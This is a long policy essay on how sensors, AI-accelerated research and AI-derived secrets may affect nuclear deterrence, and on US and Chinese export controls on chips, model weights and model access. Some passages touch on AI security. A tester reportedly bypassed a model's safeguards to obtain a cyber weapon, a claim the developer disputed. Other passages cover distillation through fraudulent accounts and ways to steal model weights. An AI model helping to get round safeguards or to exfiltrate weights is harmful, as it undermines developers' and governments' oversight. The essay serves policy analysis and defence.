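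Russia responded to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a very long-range torpedo, as answers to American missile defences. This fits the theory that defences provoke new offensive weapons, although Russia might have built some of them anyway. But both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads for years after the withdrawal, so the end of the ABM Treaty did not cause the race to deploy more warheads that its supporters had feared.

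### A ceiling on cameras

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 directly limited how much a sensor could show. It let its members, mostly NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc, fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces. The cameras could have a resolution no finer than 30 cm, so two objects had to be about that far apart to appear separately. That resolution was good enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse to show many technical details.

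The parties could check this limit because a camera's resolution on the ground depends on its height. If a camera resolves 30 cm from 3,000 metres, it will resolve about 10 cm from 1,000 metres. The parties inspected each aircraft and its cameras, photographed test targets and worked out the lowest height at which each camera was allowed to operate. Officials from the country being photographed also flew on the aircraft, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

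The ceiling applied only to these flights. American spy satellites could already take sharper pictures, and a commercial satellite launched in 2014 had a resolution of about 31 cm. The treaty therefore did more to help countries without good satellites than to protect secrets. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year.

A similar ceiling would be much harder to apply to submarine detection. An inspector can test a camera before a flight, but the range at which a navy can detect a submarine depends on the water, the submarine and the navy's software. The navy would also have no reason to let a rival's inspectors on board its vessels while they were hunting submarines.

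### Restraint without a treaty

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes the prospects for negotiations between the United States and Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine as uncertain, at least in the short to medium term. A government can still restrain itself without an agreement. Lacy recommended this for the United States in 1991, arguing that the stronger navy could accept the risk. The US Navy might hold large exercises less often, move them further from sensitive Soviet areas or invite Soviet observers. It could reverse any of these steps if the Soviet Union took advantage.

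Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. A rival can see that a navy has moved an exercise 1,000 km away, but it cannot confirm that the navy is keeping a promise not to trail its missile submarines, because a submarine that hears no pursuer may still have a very quiet one. The promise may be worth making anyway, since it could stop a commander from accidentally causing a crisis, but it would not reassure a suspicious rival.

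The United States chose the opposite course in the 1980s. Its Maritime Strategy, which the navy published in 1986, called for attack submarines to move into Soviet home waters early in a conventional war and sink Soviet submarines, including those carrying nuclear missiles. The navy expected this to keep Soviet submarines busy defending one another instead of attacking ships in the Atlantic. It also hoped that shifting the nuclear balance against Moscow would give Soviet leaders a reason to end the war.

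The political scientist Barry Posen had already warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that Soviet leaders might see attacks on their missile submarines as the start of an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. If the US Navy had sunk 5% of the remaining submarines each day, only about a fifth would have been left after a month. Each loss would have given Soviet leaders more reason to use their remaining missiles before losing those too.

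Supporters of the strategy could reply that losing its submarines would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because it would still have had land-based missiles. That would have made a deliberate Soviet nuclear attack less likely, but it also weakens the claim that sinking the submarines would have forced Moscow to make peace.

### Making forces harder to find

A state can adopt countermeasures without a rival's consent or trust. Making a submarine quieter, for example, can protect it considerably. If sound spreads freely in all directions, its strength falls with the square of distance, so a submarine that makes a quarter as much noise can be heard only half as far away. That halves the width of the strip each searcher covers. In the earlier example of eight missile submarines, a search that covered twice the patrol area had a 31% chance of finding them all. Halving the detection range cuts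 that chance to 2.5%.

Decoys work even against an attacker with an excellent sensor, as long as the attacker cannot tell them from submarines. If a country had five missile submarines and 20 convincing decoys at sea, an attacker that had located all 25 would still not know which five were the submarines.

| Contacts the attacker can destroy at once | Chance that they include all five submarines |
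|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 6% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 25 | 100% |

Decoys lose their benefit if the attacker learns to recognise them, perhaps because they cannot travel as long or as far as a real submarine. Their owner therefore has to keep testing them against the best sensors it can build.

A country can also keep different kinds of nuclear weapons. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of a country's three forces (its submarines, mobile land-based missiles and bombers), the chance of destroying all three is 73%. If the chance of destroying the submarines falls to 10%, the chance of destroying all three falls to 8%. This assumes that success against one kind of force does not make success against another more likely.

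That assumption could fail. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that widespread sensors and fast analysis of huge amounts of data might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. She wanted governments to prepare through technical measures and diplomacy before second-strike forces became easy to find. Better concealment and deception would help whatever rivals did. Mutual restraint would be harder to arrange, because many of the satellites that could help locate missile launchers also have civilian uses. An agreement could hardly ban those satellites, so it would probably have to limit how states behave, for example by keeping certain aircraft and drones away from missile bases.

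The geometry of defended waters supports Stefanick's more hopeful view that new sensors will protect submarines more than they expose them. Suppose a sensor can detect a submarine 10 km away. A country could guard a 400 km entrance to its home waters with a line of 20 such sensors, but an attacker would need more than 9,000 to watch all 3 million square kilometres inside. The defender can also connect its sensors to the shore by cable, repair them and use noisy active sonar, while the attacker has to install and operate its own in secret.

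The attacker does not have to watch the whole area at once, and some of its submarines might slip in before a crisis. Even so, a cheap and reliable sensor would probably help the defender first. It would do less for Britain or France, whose missile submarines hide in the open ocean. Satellites can watch roads and forests but not deep water, so Gottemoeller's warning may apply sooner to Russia and China, which rely heavily on mobile land-based missiles, than to the United States, which has none.

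## Whether advanced AI upsets military balances

New sensors have usually taken so long to develop that rivals had time to respond. Advanced AI could shorten that time by speeding up the research behind many sensors and weapons at once. It could also extract more information from the data existing sensors collect, or work out a rival's secrets from public facts.

### AI inside a sensor

Machine learning has so far improved submarine detection only modestly, but it may help more in finding Russian and Chinese missile launchers mounted on trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already has more satellite and signals data than its analysts can digest, and that AI could search the data much faster.

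Faster analysis helps an attacker because launchers move. A launcher travelling at 50 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres an hour after it was last sighted. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster and cuts the delay to six minutes, the attacker has only about 79 square kilometres to bombard, a hundredth of the area.

A country that carries nuclear missiles on trucks can make them harder to find by using decoys, netting over roads or faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could reach in a given time, though it also makes an accident with a nuclear missile more likely.

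However, the owner may not realise that it needs to respond. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but might not notice better analysis of data that a state already collects. Suspicion alone could also do harm. According to a RAND report quoted by GovExec (2018), even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

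AI in sensors could also make nuclear war less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that AI could make early warning of a nuclear attack more accurate and so reduce the risk of a false alarm. Critics reply that AI is too dangerous to build into nuclear systems.

### A century of research in ten years

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be at the level otherwise expected 50 years after that submarine retires.

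A navy cannot replace its submarines at that pace. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues, who wrote the paper for the AI company OpenAI, report wide disagreement about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 years. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by making flawed theories predict well enough that researchers keep using them.

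One way to test the scenario is to ask how much of the work AI would have to speed up. Theory, design and data analysis can all happen on a computer. Sea trials, manufacture and deployment cannot. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole programme speeds up by:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Progress in the 2030s if that share goes ten times faster | Progress in the 2030s if that share takes no time at all |
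|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 36 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 53 years | 100 years |
| 100% | 100 years | no limit |

AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade only by speeding up all the work tenfold or doing nine-tenths of it instantly. A smaller gain would still be serious, because even 36 years of progress between 2030 and 2040 would put the sensors of 2066 into use in 2040, when Columbia-class submarines would still have decades of service left.

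Sea trials are hard to speed up because a detector has to work in both winter storms and summer calm, so the test recordings have to cover a full year. A navy can record in many places at once, and AI can simulate some conditions, but simulations leave out any noise that nobody has measured. Deployment is slow too. If a search needed the 100,000 drones in the earlier example and factories could build 10,000 a year, building the fleet would take ten years, and rivals would see it happening. AI and robots might eventually speed up production as well, but the factories would have to be built first.

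Physical limits depend on the type of sensor. Magnetic detectors still follow the cube law, under which range grows with the cube root of sensitivity. If sensitivity doubled every decade, range would increase from 1 km to 10 km in a century. A tenfold increase every decade would extend it to more than 2,000 km in theory, but background noise would drown out the signal long before the range got that far.

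Pruet and colleagues note that AI is starting to help search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside the laboratory. They found no confirmed breakthrough, and a better superconductor would not reduce background magnetic noise.

AI would also speed up research on countermeasures. Navies could add decoys or better noise-cancelling equipment to existing submarines, but they might have to build new submarines to counter a sensor that relied on the size or shape of the hull.

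### The discoveries of autumn 2026

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether AI could make discoveries as surprising as the quantum algorithms for breaking codes. That autumn, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science.

These results make a large speed-up in theoretical work much more plausible, including theory that helps with sensing, such as better ways to pick a weak signal out of noise. They provide little evidence about the rest of a sensor programme, because a computer can check a proof in hours or days, but engineers still have to test a new submarine detector at sea.

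### Secrets that AI can work out

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics that someone clever enough could rediscover. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for example, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers rediscovered the idea and published it.

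Strong AI could make such rediscovery faster. If two rivals had equally good AI and one kept a mathematical method secret for military use, the other might soon find it anyway.

In October 2026 Anthropic, another AI company, announced that one of its Claude models had solved a puzzle about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the 1990s the NSA supplied the "seeds", or starting numbers, for elliptic curves that became a US cryptographic standard in 2000. It never explained their origin, and some people suspected it of choosing them to create a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the most popular story of their origin, that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

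Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning this story, and that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), the cryptographer who had offered a reward for solving the problem, rewrote the procedure and confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

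The difficult part was guessing the method. Two years contain only 63 million seconds, so a computer can try every possible starting time and compare the results with the published seeds. Having so few starting times also makes a hidden weakness much less likely. Valsorda calculates that the NSA could have chosen among about a billion seeds at most, whereas one suspected way of planting a weakness needed about a billion trillion. Claude's reconstruction is incomplete, because nobody yet knows why the NSA passed over roughly half of the seeds that met its other criteria.

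AI can also find cryptographic weaknesses that experts have missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Claude halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours, and each attack cost about $100,000.

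In all these cases Claude could check its guesses with public information and a computer. Many military secrets offer no such check.

| Secret | How a rival could check a guess | How long it would probably last against strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| A better algorithm for processing sonar | Try it on the rival's own recordings | Not long |
| A way to calculate an aircraft's radar echo | Compare it with measurements of a model | Not long |
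| The sound of a particular submarine | Record that submarine | Until someone records it |
| A submarine's position today | Detect the submarine | It is out of date within hours anyway |

Secrecy will protect theory less well than it did when Lockheed was designing the first stealth aircraft, but AI cannot deduce a submarine's location from the laws of physics alone.

### Why sudden gains are more dangerous

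Pruet and colleagues consider a state that is permanently behind its rival in AI and must choose between attacking the rival's AI projects and waiting. The lagging state has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but if AI improves abruptly, the state may fear that waiting will leave it defenceless.

A small calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the lagging state's rival will disarm it if it waits, *L* the loss it would then suffer, and *C* the cost of attacking. If an attack would certainly remove the danger, the state attacks when:

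*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, so that the state attacks if *p* is above 30%. With gradual gains, *p* might rise by two percentage points a year. The state risks little by waiting a year, and can spend that year building decoys that bring *p* back down. With abrupt gains, it has to decide before the jump. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival's next AI system will let the rival disarm it before it can respond, waiting has an expected loss of 40, compared with 30 for attacking, so attacking looks better.

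The harm an attack would bring on the attacker, *C*, matters just as much. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war, so *C* might be 90, and the lagging state would attack only if it were almost sure of being disarmed otherwise. For covert sabotage, *C* might be 5, which makes it tempting once *p* passes 5%. Proposals to deter a race for AI by threatening sabotage rely on this difference. If an attack has only an even chance of working, both thresholds double, so bombing would never be worthwhile and sabotage would be tempting only once *p* passed 10%.

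The lagging state has to act on its own estimate of *p*, which could be badly wrong. Pruet and colleagues argue that AI companies could help by measuring more precisely how their systems affect military research. Better measurements would reassure a state that had overestimated the danger but alarm one that had underestimated it.

### Decisive advantage or lasting deterrence

Some writers expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage over all others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn of a "strategic monopoly" on power, which a state might achieve by making the ocean transparent enough to locate submarines or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also discusses the risk that AI could locate submarines and other nuclear forces, but presents it as a reason not to race towards AGI (artificial general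 intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, letting the country leading in AI afford vast numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors. Smaller, more accurate warheads would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken moral objections to a first strike.

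Pimpale is right that cost can be the real obstacle. If each of the 100,000 drones in the earlier example cost $10 million, the fleet would cost $1 trillion. At $1 million each, it would cost $100 billion, less than the roughly $140 billion that Pruet and colleagues say the Pentagon planned to spend on research, development and testing in 2025.

However, his own figures suggest that a tenfold cut would be difficult. At two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up 49% to 69% of spending, and production the rest. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, production costs would still have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Some of those savings are plausible, because much of the price of specialised components covers design and testing.

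A tenfold cut might not be enough either. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold cut in the interceptor's price would only make the two equal. He shows the advantage reversing after a hundredfold cut, when the interceptor costs $100,000. Cheap satellites would also still face the problems Stefanick identified: cloud blocks lidar, and slow, deep submarines leave little trace on the surface.

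The lead in AI would also have to last. If the leading state takes five years to build a satellite network and the lagging state gets equally good AI after six months, the lagging state will have four and a half years to build countermeasures just as cheaply.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive if AI advances at a pace that other states can match. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher and destroy every silo almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed the attack. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. The United States also chose not to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb.

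Deception could also help the defender. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the warnings of Hendrycks and his co-authors with RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making it easier to mislead an enemy.

Command networks may be more vulnerable, since AI is already good at finding flaws in software. American nuclear command and control uses more than 150 systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the biggest uncertainty. But an attacker cannot safely test a cyberattack on the real networks, and cutting off a submarine's communications may not stop it from retaliating. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

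The two sides differ mainly over whether AI will advance faster than other states can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability", though they expect testing, bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow the military use of AI. Pimpale's scenario requires a large lead and years of construction. Over the next decade, the case for deterrence looks stronger for missile submarines than for mobile launchers, because better software could expose the launchers without any construction that a rival would notice.

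One general advance in AI could also weaken several kinds of nuclear force at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that new AI models have tended to improve in many abilities together. Such an advance would leave a state less safe than it thinks if it keeps submarines, mobile missiles and bombers so that no single breakthrough can expose them all.

Fear could do damage even if deterrence holds. Pimpale expects states to start reacting before any of these systems is complete.

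Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that winning a race to AGI offers less than its supporters hope. In the version published by LawAI, they argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it undermines deterrence, everyone will be in danger whoever wins. This overlooks the possibility that AI exposes most, but not all, of a rival's weapons. Some American planners would value that because it could limit the cities lost to retaliation to, say, two instead of twenty.

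*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Much of the preparation this requires, such as making AI systems more resilient and developing counters to a rival's new weapons, would be useful whether or not advanced AI upsets military balances.

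### Can governments hold AI back?

The five questions about controlling a technology have different answers for the chips that run AI, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the published methods for building models. The answers below are rough judgements.

| | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Published methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes, the factories and machines that make the best chips | Only while the developer controls every copy | None |
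| Possible suppliers | Very few | A few for the strongest models, many for models slightly behind | Anyone who has read them |
| Military use distinct from civilian? | No | No | No |
| Time to build one's own | Probably many years for the best | Months to a few years, given enough chips | None |
| Would a rival gain from a shared limit? | Yes, if both sides fear sudden gains and can check | Yes, if it keeps dangerous models from terrorists | Very little |
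| Most promising restriction | Export denial, and perhaps a negotiated limit | Secrecy and strong security | None after publication |

Chips are the easiest part of advanced AI to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make, but better methods reduce the number of chips a state needs. If the computing required for a given ability halves every year, a state with an eighth of the leader's chips can match the leader's present abilities in three years, though the leader's abilities will have improved by then.

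An AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are valuable and very easy to copy. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. After even one successful theft, the developer cannot make them secret again.

Chip controls would slow AI-driven research the most, because it needs large amounts of compute for years. They would do little to limit AI in sensors, because a neural network that detects submarines by sound can run on ordinary computers. They would also be a weak defence against AI that uncovers secrets. An attack like the one on HAWK costs $100,000, so a state that had stolen a strong model's weights would need relatively few chips to mount one.

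## Denying rivals advanced AI: chips, models and knowledge

The United States has concentrated on denying its rivals advanced chips, and has done much less to control finished models.

### Why chips are a chokepoint

Developers train large models on chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

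The narrowest point is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. The smallest detail it can draw is roughly:

*d* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, so they can draw details of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an *NA* of 0.33, so they can draw details of about 12 nanometres. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has not let it export any to China.

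Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with the older machines, but every extra exposure is another chance to spoil the chip. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure succeeds 99% of the time, 82% of the chips would work with one exposure per layer, but only 45% would work with four.

American law can also restrict chips that are made abroad and never enter the United States. The US government claims the right to require a licence for the products of any foreign factory that uses American software or equipment, as every leading factory does.

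### Thresholds and reversals

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Each chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992.

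Nvidia responded with the H800, which ran as fast as its best chip but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links and began to count a chip's score per square millimetre, to stop sellers from escaping the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Many chips with a lower score per square millimetre still needed a licence if their total score was 2,400 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370.

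| Nvidia chip | Score | Links to other chips | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | No licence needed until April 2025; government agreed to license sales that summer |
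| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Normally refused; considered case by case from January 2026 |

A single score cannot measure how good a chip is for both training and running models. The H20 was poor for training but good for running models, because its memory is faster than the H100's.

The last two rows show how much policy changed. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July and then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the official score. The administration had also announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of some models.

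### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Until recently this was mostly legal, because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of a computer.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by regulating the chips' owner. Under the rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers were given 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export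 restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means a total score above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and leading developers had already used more than that in a single training run by 2025. The limit is therefore low enough to keep a customer from training a leading model in one place.

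The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that are linked and work as one. A company might rent 750 chips in each of 20 separate centres and have 15,000 in all. It could not easily train one model on them, because the centres would have to exchange data constantly, which would probably count as a link. Running finished models, or using them to write training material, requires no such exchange.

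The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. This spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can train a language model with different software. A regulator would have to check what the chips were doing, which is difficult without hardware that can prove how a chip is used. Data centres also have to find out who really owns their customers, and a shell company can hide that.

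### Smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

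Senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also described new software that helps Nvidia detect smuggling, but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

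The testimony shows that chips are being smuggled, but not how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. They would be much less useful for training a leading model if they were scattered among dozens of buyers.

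AI chips are much easier to smuggle than the huge machine tools that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union, since a server with eight H100s weighs only about 130 kg. But a large cluster is hard to hide, because 100,000 H100s and their cooling use as much electricity as a small city.

### Copying a model's abilities

A developer short of chips can save some of the work by training on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

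If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models on 15 trillion or more, about a thousand times as many. Distillation therefore does not replace the first and most expensive stage of training. It may help a lot with the later stages, because a model can learn more from one well-reasoned answer than from many pages of ordinary web text. American companies can close suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning, but they cannot hide the answers from paying customers.

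Openly released weights make even distillation unnecessary, since anyone can download the whole model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released model, has 1.6 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 20 H100s. With a few more chips for working space, a country that could never train such a model can run it on three servers.

Many of the best open models are now Chinese, so an American ban on releasing model weights would deny China little. It might do more to limit smaller states and terrorist groups, but only if Chinese companies also stopped releasing their weights.

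### Keeping the weights from thieves

Companies that keep their weights private have to protect them from spies as well as ordinary hackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal them, including bribing employees and breaking into data centres. It also describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

One useful defence against theft relies on a model being much larger than the text it produces. A server that sends 1,000 users 100 characters a second each needs to send only about 100 kilobytes a second. If its hardware limited it to that rate, a thief would need 116 days to extract a trillion weights, compared with a little over two hours on an ordinary fast connection. A thief could shorten this by using several servers at once or compressing the weights, but the company would still have much more time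 to notice.

Such a limit does not protect what people know. An engineer who moves to a rival company can bring years of experience of what works and what fails. Most of this is legal, but some is not. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

### What a company's restraint buys

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was unusually good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their software first. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

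The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months before the general public had a comparable model, and somewhat longer if the safeguards worked. How long it kept the ability from rivals depends on how far ahead Anthropic was. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found its improvement in discovering them less clear.

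If defenders who have such a model repair 10% of their remaining serious flaws each week, they will have repaired 61% after nine weeks and 96% after thirty. The longer head start protects them much better, because an attacker may need only one flaw. But it lasts only if every other company with a similar model also withholds its model, and nobody can require that of a company in another country.

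Withholding a model can also draw rivals' attention to its abilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Anthropic could hardly have warned software makers without revealing what Mythos could do.

### The order of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using that model and Mythos 5, a more restricted version. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

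David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown it could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing one model did little to limit what foreign attackers could do.

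Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models, and Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

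The episode showed that a government can shut off a model within hours as long as the developer holds every copy, but also that such an order is blunt. Rozenshtein points out that controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them, but would have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

### China's own list

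On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports, including technology for AI that writes and alters malicious code, and require a licence for others. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a large model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the ten best in the world.

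The draft's broad exemptions cover technology already public through open release or academic papers, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion weights and is not open, would need a licence. Foreigners could still use any of these models through a website or an app. AsiaOne reports that companies would get simplified licensing for future open releases.

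| | American controls | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for the most powerful, wherever they are made | Some chip-design technology |
| Private weights | No general control since the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence for the largest or best models |
| Open weights | Free to release | Exempt once released; simplified licensing for new releases |
| Use over the internet | Free, apart from the order of June 2026 | Free |
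| Sale of an AI company to foreigners | Mainly a matter for investment rules | Must register if it transfers listed technology |

The United States and China have partly swapped positions. The US AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences for the private weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The United States formally repealed the rule a month after China proposed the same threshold.

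The last row reflects the case of Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. The American company Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong credits the case with pushing Beijing towards clearer rules about which technology may leave the country. Without waiting for the final list, China's commerce ministry (2026) has required exporters since 16 October to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already begun but not completed.

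The draft would do little to stop foreign militaries from using Chinese AI, because they could download the open models. It would give Beijing more control over who acquires China's AI companies, their engineers' methods and their private models, as well as something to withhold or trade in talks with Washington. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had already discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

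### How long a shortage of compute delays a rival

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *r* each year, and a rival has 1/*D* of the leader's compute, the rival will match the leader's present abilities after a delay, in years, of:

ln *D* / ln *r*

With a tenfold disadvantage and a threefold fall each year, the delay is 2.1 years.

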